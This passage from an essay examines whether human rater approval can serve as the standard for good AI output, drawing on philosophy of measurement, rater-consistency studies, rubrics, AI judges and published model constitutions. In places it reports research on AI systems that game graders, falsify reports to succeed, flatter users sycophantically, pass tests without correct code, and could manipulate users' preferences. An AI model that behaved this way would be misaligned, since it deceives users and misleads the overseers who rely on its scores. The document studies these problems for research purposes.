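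The honesty result appeared again in a second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed. For coding style, the trend was clear on some programming tasks and uncertain on others. The versions tested were unfinished, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Their grader was a program that marks code, so the study does not show a model learning to please human raters. The researchers expect the strategy to spread with more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards raises a model's score under almost any scoring system, which would include one based on people's choices.

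### The case for better approval

Someone who wants to keep approval as the standard can reasonably reply that the raters in these studies were hurried, poorly informed or flattered, and that nobody should define good output by what such people click. The second measures were often approval too, but of a better kind. Wen's answer key for the reading questions recorded the judgments of three to five people who had no time limit. Hosking's second measure came from three researchers reading carefully, and OpenAI's came from a handful of experienced testers. On this view, the studies show that approval under poor conditions differed from approval under better ones, and they give no reason to think that good output is anything more than what people approve of under the right conditions.

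Developers have acted on part of this reply. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. There is also evidence that ordinary approval contains better information than developers usually get from it. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model picked more truthful answers when the user in the conversation explicitly asked for the truth.

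More ratings of the same kind would not be enough to remove sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case with unlimited data and concludes that the bias lies in people's preferences, not in a reward model's failure to learn them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't record whether the winner was better or only more agreeable. That seems too strong, since a rater who knows the right answer can reject the agreeable wrong one, and a reward model would learn the difference from enough choices like that.

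More time is not always enough. One of Wen's reward models learned from judges who had no time limit, and training with it still raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41 to 65 percent. This doesn't refute the reply, because the people accepting the answers were in a hurry and the reward model only imitated the unhurried judges. Three weeks of using a sycophantic AI system didn't put Ibrahim's participants off it either. Three weeks may be too short to test long-term satisfaction, if that is the better kind of approval, or people may keep liking something that makes the rest of their social life a little less satisfying.

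The reply is most convincing for questions of fact, where raters under better conditions can go back to the passage or run the program. Their approval then agrees with the second measure because they have checked the same things. But a program that fails 20 of its 34 tests would fail them whether or not anyone approved of it.

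## Testing and repairing the rating procedure, 2021 to 2026

Giving raters more time doesn't help much if they disagree about what they are judging. Since 2021, some researchers have therefore tested raters with methods from psychology and political science. Developers have changed what raters do, or replaced part of their judging with written documents, AI models and automatic checks.

### From a vague word to a number

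In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought construct validity into the debate about fair computer systems. They complain that computer scientists often treat a quality and its measure as the same thing, which makes it hard to foresee where the two will differ. One of their examples is a type of model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The care was meant for the people with the greatest needs, but many of the models predicted future costs instead. People who have trouble getting treatment cost less than equally sick people who get it easily. Only 18 percent of the patients one model picked were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.

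Comparing a measure with similar ones may not reveal this sort of fault. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a score for a defendant's risk of committing another crime will probably agree with other such scores if they all count arrests as crimes. Repeating a measurement can reveal other faults. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. We can distrust that score without knowing how good the teacher was, just as Regnault could reject mercury without knowing the true temperature.

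In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe. The instrument is the procedure, including the raters, their instructions and the rule for combining their answers. The measurements are the results of applying the instrument.

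The main example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher chooses the groups, such as women or people with disabilities, and lists patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Raters then count how often each pattern appears in each AI output, and the researcher adds up the counts. An output that compares a group to animals twice and to a disease once would score 3.

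Once the definition is written down, people can argue about it before anyone rates anything. Someone with a disability might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". More careful counting would not fix that omission, because it is a fault in the definition, whereas a rater overlooking a comparison to animals is a fault in the instrument.

Wallach and her co-authors think AI researchers often don't define what they are measuring. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, for example, left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. In 2022, Anthropic similarly let raters interpret "helpful" as they saw fit.

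In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) also wants stricter measurement, but argues that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it. Taken literally, this is close to Bridgman's 1927 view. The milder claim, that the choice of test limits what people can justifiably say about a system, is compatible with Wallach's four levels.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written definitions of hateful rhetoric and digital empathy with definitions adapted from published research. One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring them. All the definitions of hateful rhetoric, including the one adapted from published research, got 1 out of 5 for clarity. For empathy, a definition that an AI model wrote from a single prompt got 4, the one adapted from published research got 2, and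 one from a more elaborate team of AI agents got 1. Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, are too few to settle how useful AI is for writing definitions, but the low scores they gave suggest that careful people also struggle to write down what they mean.

### The same rater, asked again

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters' answers express preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Later researchers suggested that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

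The paper distinguishes four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no view but has to click something. A constructed preference is a view the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the answer. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though the rater may hold it weakly.

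Researchers can look for these by asking the same person again and changing one thing:

- the date, which mainly exposes non-attitudes
- the wording, which exposes constructed preferences
- the order of the answers, which exposes careless rating
- the item, using several that should draw on the same value, to see whether the rater takes a coherent position

A rater's score on the first test is the share of repeated items they judge the same way. Someone who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, the researchers count two ratings as the same if they differ by up to 15 points. The test is cheap, since repeating 5 percent of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill.

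Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example of an AI answer | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
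| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These figures don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. They also classified cases partly by topic. They could not imagine a real preference about a greeting, so they called all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk non-attitudes. A broader count found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20 percent. But the AI's two answers were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and raters may have good reasons to score different answers differently.

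For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Ghafouri's team picked seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one request was worse, but 7.9 percent of the time a rater scored the milder one more than 15 points higher.

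A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group saw some difference between them, perhaps because wanting more power sounds less sinister than ignoring alarms. That difference might explain a modest gap in ratings, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 100 to 0.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. If so, developers could change what an AI system learns about harm just by changing which raters they keep.

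The paper's appendix supports a smaller effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings given by the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3 percent, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent of 150, which may be where the published figure comes from.

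The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings. If inconsistency were only random noise, it should not push the average in one direction. But this analysis measured inconsistency without repeating any items:

inconsistency = (variance of a rater's scores within one theme) / (variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores)

The formula counts raters as inconsistent if their scores for requests on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, vary widely. But Li's team had deliberately included milder and more serious requests, so a careful rater's scores should vary. A rater who scored every self-harm request 95 or more would look very consistent. The link between consistency and severity may therefore partly reflect raters who condemn everything on a sensitive subject. Ghafouri and his co-authors leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

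Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same ratings as information about people's values. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful. Personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and adding combinations of traits raised this to 7 percent. Both teams can be right, since people may differ in their values and also give unstable answers.

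Some researchers already discard unstable choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. Their choices were inconsistent when they had called one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on choices where one answer was "much better". This makes the test less noisy but leaves out close decisions.

Close comparisons have a large effect on reward models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30 percent of the training comparisons. Swapping the closest comparisons nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while swapping the clearest ones did much less damage. The usual accuracy test can miss swapped answers. When Wu swapped a random 10 percent of comparisons, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

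Raters' explanations are not a reliable check either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices, but four times per person, the page replaced the chosen answer with the rejected one. The raters missed 91 percent of the swaps. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". The original choices may still have been sound, because raters saw the two answers side by side when choosing but not when explaining. However, a developer who read this rater's explanation would have taken it as support for the rejected answer.

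### Three meanings of "helpful"

A rater can pass every consistency test and still measure the wrong thing. In an example from Ghafouri's team, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean actionable.

Suppose someone asks an AI system what to do after a parent's dementia diagnosis. One answer explains how the disease progresses, another is mainly sympathetic, and a third lists whom to call and which forms to fill in. Each rater picks the answer that fits their reading of "helpful" and would make the same choice next week or if the question were reworded. Their preferences are genuine, but they concern three different qualities. If most of the panel read "helpful" as "informative", the reward model will learn to give informative answers high scores, and repeating the ratings will not show why.

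The raters may agree about what this person needs and only understand the word differently. If so, the remedy is a clearer question, and training a separate AI system for each rater would preserve the misunderstanding. Developers can find such differences by interviewing raters or by looking for questions that two groups answer differently even though they agree on related questions.

These methods could show that the whole panel reads the word the same way, but that reading could still be wrong. For example, every rater could take "helpful" to mean "long".

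### Scoring rubrics

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a rubric, a scoring guide with concrete examples, to stop raters from applying their own definitions of "good". Raters might judge separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, instead of whether it is good. The rubric is then the standard, so a rater who ignores it makes a mistake even if the choice was sincere.

Someone still has to decide what goes into the rubric and how much each part counts. Suppose one answer scores 2 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 5 for clarity, while another scores 5, 3 and 3. With equal weights, the first wins by 12 to 11. If accuracy counts double, the second wins by 16 to 14. The rubric's author therefore decides part of what counts as a good answer, which would otherwise be left to the raters. This is often an improvement, because other people can read the rubric and object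 to it. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that some disputes that appear to be about fairness formulas are really about values, and that people should debate those values openly.

A rubric corrects raters who misunderstood the question, but doesn't give them knowledge they lack. A rater who wrongly believes that the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine stories will give full marks for accuracy to an answer that says so.

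### More time and AI judges

Ghafouri's team also recommends realistic time limits, pay that doesn't penalize slow work, and an "unsure" button. The team keeps approval as the standard but assumes, as Christiano did with his imagined overseer, that a considered judgment is better than a hasty one. The button should remove some non-attitudes, because raters without a view would no longer have to invent one.

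An AI system can also help raters by finding a source they can check, such as a reference book that gives the number of stories. But if it only produces an argument for one of the answers, raters have another piece of persuasive text to judge, and Wen's experiments showed how easily such text can mislead people in a hurry.

Some developers replace raters with AI judges. Researchers usually validate the judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, so human approval remains the standard even though no person rates the new answers. Ghafouri and his co-authors object that agreement with people means little on items where those people had no real preference. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to AI judges, including whether their scores predict other things that should accompany the quality being measured.

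AI judges have their own weaknesses. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false report between 4 and 33 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5 percent of the time when it could look back at its reasoning, but 51.7 percent when it had given only its choice. When Wu openly pressed the models to change their minds, they usually did, at a median rate of 91 percent across the 13 models with usable results.

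### Constitutions and specifications

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published a long description of how its models should behave, titled *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the document's principles during training to criticize and revise its own responses, so Anthropic doesn't rely on human feedback alone. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the document to generate training data and rank responses.

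The constitution can correct rater approval because it gives Anthropic a reason to reject a response that conflicts with it, even if raters like the response. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, the constitution serves largely as a systematized concept, while the AI model that ranks responses is part of the instrument. The model may misapply a principle, or the principle itself may be bad. Anthropic's wording gives the document authority over the company's own vision but leaves open whether that vision is right. Defining good output as whatever fits the constitution would repeat the operationalist mistake, with the document replacing rater approval.

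Choosing the principles by survey is complicated. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. People might also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which the researchers regard as equivalent.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's testers had already applied the Spec to GPT-4o. The company uses it for both training and evaluation, and has released prompts for testing models against it. This makes the standard public, but if a model was trained to follow the Spec, passing a test based on it shows only that the model follows the Spec.

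Evidence that the Spec itself is wrong has to come from elsewhere. OpenAI says it has changed the document substantially since 2024 as it learned about users' preferences and needs, adapted to new capabilities and received public comments. Approval therefore still influences the standard, but more slowly. Someone deciding whether to change a rule can ask why users liked a response, whereas a reward model receives only their choice.

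### Working out what the rater believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to correct raters' mistakes without replacing their values. In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. Ordinary training then rewards the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could infer that the raters value grasping, and reward the robot for grasping instead.

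Lang and Forré assume that people judge behavior by its features:

rating = sum over all features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present × how much the rater values it)

Suppose the features are grasping the ball and moving smoothly. In one video, the hand moves smoothly to a spot in front of the ball, and a rater mistakenly believes it has grasped the ball and rates the performance 12. In another video, the rater sees smooth movement but no grasp and gives a rating of 2. Smooth movement is therefore worth 2 and grasping is worth 10. The first performance involved only smooth movement, so its corrected rating is 2.

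This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If the rater always believed that both features were present or both absent, developers could learn from the ratings that the features are worth 12 together, but not how much each is worth. Developers also have to know what the rater believed and what actually happened. Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of the rater's beliefs, but their work is mathematical and they report no experiments.

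The method's standard is the score that the rater's own values would give if applied to the true facts, so a rater makes a mistake when their score differs from it. The hard part is establishing the facts. Lang and Forré mention a rater who can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. To correct that rater's score, someone or something else has to check the proof.

### Checks that don't need approval

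A computer can check a proof written in a formal language by confirming that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps, definitions and accepted axioms. The proof's elegance does not affect the result. The check fully replaces rater approval, but only for judging logical validity.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone defines "prime number" in a way that accidentally includes 1, the computer may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Tests of programs have a similar limit. Wen's models learned to pass two simple tests without getting better at writing correct programs.

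Ghafouri and colleagues accept that automatic checks may make human ratings less central, but they expect people to keep deciding what is helpful, acceptable or safe. Even a correct proof may be trivial, or too obscure to help the person who asked for it.

Automatic marking doesn't settle what a test measures either. Wallach and colleagues note that tests of mathematical reasoning are based on different ideas of reasoning, and some score only the final answer while others also assess the steps. On some of these tests, scores have correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. A computer can confirm that a model's answer to 7 × 8 is correct, but this check doesn't show whether the model calculated the answer or remembered it.

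## What allowed scientists to correct their instruments, and whether raters can be corrected the same way

Longer time limits, clearer instructions and automatic checks change how developers judge AI output. Such a change is a correction only if the new procedure judges the same quality better, and developers usually have no list of true verdicts to compare it with. Physicists had no list of true temperatures either, yet they replaced one thermometer after another and had good reasons to call the later ones better. Since Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), philosophers have explained this success in several ways. They disagree about truth, but they identify similar conditions for it.

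### Three buckets of water

In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being stuck on the coordination problem until he thought of epistemic iteration. In this process, scientists start from a provisional standard and correct it with what they learn by using it.

People first judged warmth by touch, and they accepted a tube of liquid as a sign of warmth because the liquid rose when they felt warmer. But if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while the tube gives a single reading. People came to trust the tube over their hands, and someone who shivers while the room thermometer stays steady now suspects a fever. Isaac adds that caves feel cooler in summer than in winter, although they are warmer.

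As with Regnault's mercury thermometers, people could see that touch was an unreliable guide to temperature without knowing the true temperature. A machine that learned to predict how warm things would feel to people would not have helped, because it would have copied their mistakes. A reward model, which learns to predict raters' judgments, copies mistakes in the same way.

Scientists likewise first trusted electron microscopes because the images matched those of good light microscopes, and then used them to see details that no light microscope could show.

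Chang doesn't claim that iteration always works. In mathematics, you can find the square root of 2 by repeating one rule: take a guess, divide 2 by it, and average the result with the guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5 and then about 1.417, which is close to the answer. Physicists had no such rule for getting from an unmarked tube to a numbered thermometer. A line of research can also fail, as the alchemists' attempts to make gold did.

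Repeated correction can also settle on a stable result that isn't the best one. Psychiatrists raised this worry with Chang because their diagnostic categories kept changing. He replied that a stable classification has value even if a better one exists, and that there may be several good ones. Stable ratings are less reassuring. If raters and an AI system have adapted to each other, approval could be steady because the system has learned which mistakes the raters miss.

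Isaac explains that Chang judges a new standard by aims people already have, such as consistency and precision, rather than by how close it comes to the truth. On this view, raters could improve even if no list of true verdicts exists.

### Clocks and caesium atoms

Eran Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, thinks the coordination problem looks hopeless only to people who insist on starting from something certain. Scientists work out what a quantity is at the same time as they work out how to measure it, and they make progress when theory and instruments fit each other better than before.

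In Tal's account, a reading becomes a result only through a model, a simplified description of the instrument, the object and their surroundings. Isaac recounts Tal's main example, the measurement of time. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular transition in caesium atoms at absolute zero. No laboratory can cool atoms that far, so physicists calculate how much the real atoms depart from the ideal ones and correct the clock. The best caesium clocks are too complex to run continuously, so laboratories use them to calibrate ordinary atomic clocks. World time is an average of many clocks, weighted towards those that fitted earlier averages well.

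The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two requirements for such a model. The results should fit what people already accept about the quantity, which suggests that the instrument is measuring the right thing. Different instruments and conditions should also give the same results, which suggests that the results describe the object rather than a quirk of one device.

A company could average raters' scores the way laboratories average clocks, and give more weight to raters who usually agree with the majority. If most raters missed errors in polished answers, this weighting would reduce the influence of the few who caught them. Averaging clocks is safer because laboratories also check them against caesium atoms.

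A developer could also model raters as scientists modelled their instruments, by writing down how a rater's choice depends on an answer's accuracy, its polish and what the rater already believed. The mathematical proposal for inferring raters' values from their mistaken beliefs is a model of this kind. But to test such a model, the developer needs some answers whose accuracy people can check without using the model.

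### What agreement is evidence of

Realists have a simpler explanation for why different instruments agree, which is that they respond to the same property. The psychologist Denny Borsboom applies this idea to mental tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he calls a test a valid measure of a quality only if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

Researchers can check the causal part of Borsboom's definition by changing one thing at a time. When Findeis's team planted errors in answers, raters were less likely to choose those answers, so accuracy does affect approval. But polish can affect approval too, and a rating that depends a little on accuracy and a lot on polish would still satisfy the definition, which is a weakness when it is used to test ratings.

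Isaac defends a narrower realism. He thinks measurement reveals fixed points, such as the boiling point of water and absolute zero, and the distances between them. Physicists could change their whole theory of temperature without moving those points. His evidence is that different methods converge and their results become more precise. In the late nineteenth century, different methods of estimating Avogadro's constant often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 2014 physicists had measured it to at least nine significant figures.

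Isaac considers precise agreement between measurements harder to achieve than a tidy classification, because people can redraw a category to exclude an awkward case but can't change the number line to bring two readings closer together. If atomic clocks ran irregularly, no way of weighting their readings would make them agree so precisely.

Ratings offer much less of this evidence. Isaac doesn't count a procedure as measurement if it only puts things in order, and a choice between two answers gives only an order. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* describes a similar standard for quantities such as temperature and electric current. Scientists showed that the differences between particular values stayed stable under controlled conditions and were nearly the same across instruments. Reward models do produce distances between answers, but these reflect how consistently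 people choose one answer over another.

Agreement can also point to a common cause, an idea that the philosopher Wesley Salmon used in 1984 to argue that atoms exist. Fire makes objects feel hot, melts ice and pushes mercury up a tube. A single cause explains these effects better than a series of coincidences would, and "temperature" is a sensible name for it. On this view, people look for agreement because it helps them find such causes.

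Two separate causes can also go together for a while. Children get taller as they get older, so you could estimate their ages fairly well with a tape measure, but this wouldn't work for adults. Good writing and accuracy may be related in the same way. People who explain a subject clearly have often studied it, which gives readers some reason to trust clear explanations, but a language model can write just as clearly about something it has got wrong.

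Perrier expects AI systems to have stable hidden attributes, and would take coherent, predictive measurements as evidence that an attribute is real. By that standard, researchers may find good evidence for factual accuracy and none for a single quality called "good output".

### Applying the conditions to raters

Chang, Tal and Isaac disagree about what we learn from a successful measurement, but their examples share several features. People had a rough sense of the quality before they measured it. They had several procedures that could fail for different reasons, and in some cases more than one procedure worked. They knew some regularities that a good measurement should fit, and they were willing to demote the standard they had started with.

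People's rough sense of a good answer, which is quite definite on factual questions, helps only if somebody tries to improve it. The dictator game in economics shows what can happen when nobody does. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In 2011 Engel combined the results of 445 studies of the game and called the amount people gave "generosity". Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, objects that Engel, like many others who use the game, didn't explain what the word meant. The amount given also depended on the stakes and on whether the recipient seemed deserving.

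Jiménez-Buedo considers a charitable reading she calls "provisional operationalism", in which researchers define generosity as whatever the game measures and refine the idea later, as physicists did with temperature. She doubts this is happening, because many researchers use the game to study other subjects, such as discrimination, and take little interest in what the donations represent. She also points out that it is too early to know whether the work will converge. Companies that collect ratings to choose between products are in much the same position. A circular definition can be a reasonable start, but collecting more ratings won't improve it unless somebody also works on what "good" should mean.

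Developers have plenty of independent procedures for checking facts and programs, such as reference books and program tests, whose results don't depend on a confident tone or neat formatting. They have fewer for judging whether a reply is comforting, since nearly all of those involve asking people.

Developers can easily compare raters' choices with an answer key for short factual answers, but extending the procedure beyond them is harder. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, describes the same problem for a new instrument with a wider range than the old one. The two may agree wherever both work, but the new one may develop an error beyond that range, or the two may have been measuring different quantities all along. He argues that dimensional analysis, which uses the units of quantities to limit how they can be related, offers a solution in physics. "Good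 output" has no units, so developers can't use that solution when they move from short replies to long research reports.

Physicists could use the gas laws to check a temperature reading against pressure and volume. Developers know few such regularities about good output in general. They can predict that a correct program will pass a new test and that a correct repair manual will help people fix things. But no comparable law connects accuracy, kindness and brevity, so developers have very little to check a score against when it combines all three.

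Developers can give raters' judgments less authority, and OpenAI did something similar when it promised to let concerns about behavior block the launch of a model that users liked. But this can go too far. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* warns that if psychiatrists replace patients' reports with objective measures, they may neglect parts of conscious experience. Similarly, if someone finds a reply cold, a test that scores it as warm is a poor reason to tell them they are wrong.

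So factual accuracy meets these conditions about as well as many quantities in science, while overall goodness meets few of them. Tal similarly doubts that repeated refinement can settle what well-being questionnaires measure, because ethical considerations also matter and vary with context.

### The argument against approval as a definition

The charge that a developer has repeated operationalism's mistake can be put as a short argument:

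1. If rater approval defines good output, raters who follow the rating procedure correctly never approve of bad output.
2. Raters who follow the procedure correctly sometimes approve of bad output, such as an answer with a factual mistake that they failed to notice.
3. Therefore, rater approval does not define good output.

The first premise follows from what a definition is, which is Gillies's point about automatic validity. The second requires only one example, not a theory of goodness. It assumes that if someone wants to know how many stories a tower has and the answer gives the wrong number, the answer is bad in that respect and nothing else in it makes up for the mistake.

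An operationalist can reject the second premise by insisting that the answer was good because the rater approved of it. Once the rater learned the facts, she would probably say that she had been wrong, and the operationalist would have to tell her that she had not. This position is consistent, but it no longer concerns what she and most customers mean by a good answer.

The argument applies to anyone who treats rater approval as the final test of good output, whether or not they explicitly define good output that way. Developers who use approval as a proxy and check it in other ways are not affected.

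### Approval under ideal conditions

A more attractive option is to define good output as whatever raters would approve of if they, like Christiano's imaginary overseer Hugh, knew the facts and had time to think. Anyone who defines it this way accepts the argument's conclusion and treats actual ratings as measurements of ideal approval.

The definition depends on what makes a rater "ideal." If it only takes a day in a good library, ideal raters could still be wrong about a question that takes a year to answer. If ideal raters are those who always reach the right verdict, the definition assumes the notion of rightness that approval was supposed to supply. The definition also seems to get the explanation backwards for factual questions, since informed raters approve of an answer because it is correct. It works much better for judging whether a condolence letter is tactful, because there may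 be nothing to find out beyond the considered reactions of sensible readers.

Nobody can carry out the ideal procedure, but developers can check whether ratings change less as conditions improve. Suppose a second hour of study changes 20 of 100 verdicts, a third changes 6 and a fourth changes 2. The shrinking changes resemble the shrinking corrections to the air thermometer, and they are some reason to trust the later verdicts more. Those verdicts could still be wrong, because all the raters might be relying on the same mistaken encyclopedia.

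### Approval as a convention

Some rules of measurement are conventions, and a developer might say that approval is one of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of the rule that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. If a force stretched every object equally along the way, no experiment could reveal it. Reichenbach concluded that "the rod keeps its length" is a rule for using the word "length" and is neither true nor false.

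Reichenbach needed a convention because no evidence could settle the question. Evidence can settle how many stories a tower has or whether a program runs, so those questions don't need a convention, and adopting one can't make a wrong answer right. A convention is more useful for questions such as whether an assistant should use bullet points by default.

Tal also thinks conventionalists underestimate how far experiments guided the choices they call conventional, such as the choice of air thermometers, and overlook how gradually standards improve. The designers of today's atomic time scale kept it compatible with the older astronomical scales while greatly reducing the uncertainty. A strict conventionalist sees replacing a standard as only a change in how people use a word, and so finds it hard to explain why the change was progress.

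A company that defines "preferred answer" by its panel's choices can still revise that rule for good reasons, but those reasons will come from outside the rule, such as complaints from customers who regretted following a preferred answer.

### No fact to be missed

Many of the errors that researchers have found in ratings concern dates, programs and invented statistics. These would still be errors if there were no facts about goodness for approval to miss. The view that there are no such facts is a serious position in moral philosophy, but it does little to support defining good output as whatever raters approve of.

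If there are no facts about goodness, no fact favors approval over another standard. Using a different panel, a written constitution or a coin toss would be no more mistaken. A developer who prefers approval to a coin toss needs some other reason, for instance that approval helps people get what they want, and ratings can fail to do that.

Chang's account suggests that raters can correct their judgments even if there are no facts about what makes an answer good. A rater who wanted safe medical advice and learns that she approved a dangerous dose has a reason to change her verdict. Doubt about whether such facts exist matters more when raters agree on all the other facts and still disagree about the answer. There may then be nothing left to measure, and somebody has to decide whose approval should count.

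### A bath does not adapt to the thermometer

A cold thermometer cools a hot bath slightly, and physicists can calculate by how much. Unlike the bath, a system trained on approval changes in whatever ways raise its ratings. An earlier check of the raters can therefore become a poor guide, even if the raters are as good as before.

An AI system may also change the people who judge it, a problem physicists didn't face because the water baths they measured didn't alter their idea of hotness. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines the aim as a person's true experienced well-being over time. A system can't observe this, so it has to estimate it from behavior, feedback and language. Its actions can shape that person's later preferences and beliefs, so it might raise the estimate through manipulation. The paper proposes using people's "meta-preferences" to limit how a system may pursue the estimate.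 For example, someone might enjoy replies that agree with her but not want an assistant to make her more dependent on agreement.

Disagreement is also weaker evidence of error in judgments about values than in temperature readings. Regnault could reject a type of thermometer when two thermometers of that type disagreed, because a bath has only one temperature. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job to care for her father. One panel of raters prefers an answer that stresses her savings, and another prefers one that stresses the time he has left. Neither panel has to be wrong. But a developer should first check whether the panels still disagree when given the same facts. If they do, the difference is more likely to be about values.

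Some concepts may never fit on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt on concepts such as poverty, whose boundaries are fuzzy and depend on context. They recommend using several measures, or different measures for different purposes. "Good output" seems to be such a concept, so developers might do better to report accuracy, usefulness and manner separately than to look for a single correct score.

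Raters have an advantage over thermometers because they can explain their readings. A rater might say she rejected an answer because it recommended twice the normal dose, and anyone can look that up. If the recommended dose turns out to be normal, she can change her mind, and her old verdict was a mistake by her own standards. Explanations aren't always reliable, as Wu found when raters readily justified answers they had rejected. They are most useful when they name something another person can check. A change of mind is also better evidence when it follows a new fact than when it follows persuasion by the system being tested.

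### One hundred repairs

An invented example shows what developers could conclude from three kinds of evidence. An AI system advises 100 people on how to repair their washing machines. One rater spends a minute on each answer and approves or rejects it. Another does the same but spends an hour on each answer and consults the manual. All the owners follow the advice as best they can, and a month later someone records whether each machine works.

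| Quick verdict | Verdict after study | Machine a month later | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Works | 52 |
| Approve | Approve | Broken | 6 |
| Approve | Reject | Works | 4 |
| Approve | Reject | Broken | 14 |
| Reject | Approve | Works | 9 |
| Reject | Approve | Broken | 2 |
| Reject | Reject | Works | 3 |
| Reject | Reject | Broken | 10 |

Without the column for the machines, a developer would see that the two raters agree on 71 answers and disagree on 29. If each answer has one correct verdict, at least one rater is wrong in each of the 29 cases, but the count doesn't show which. The manual gives some reason to favor the slower rater.

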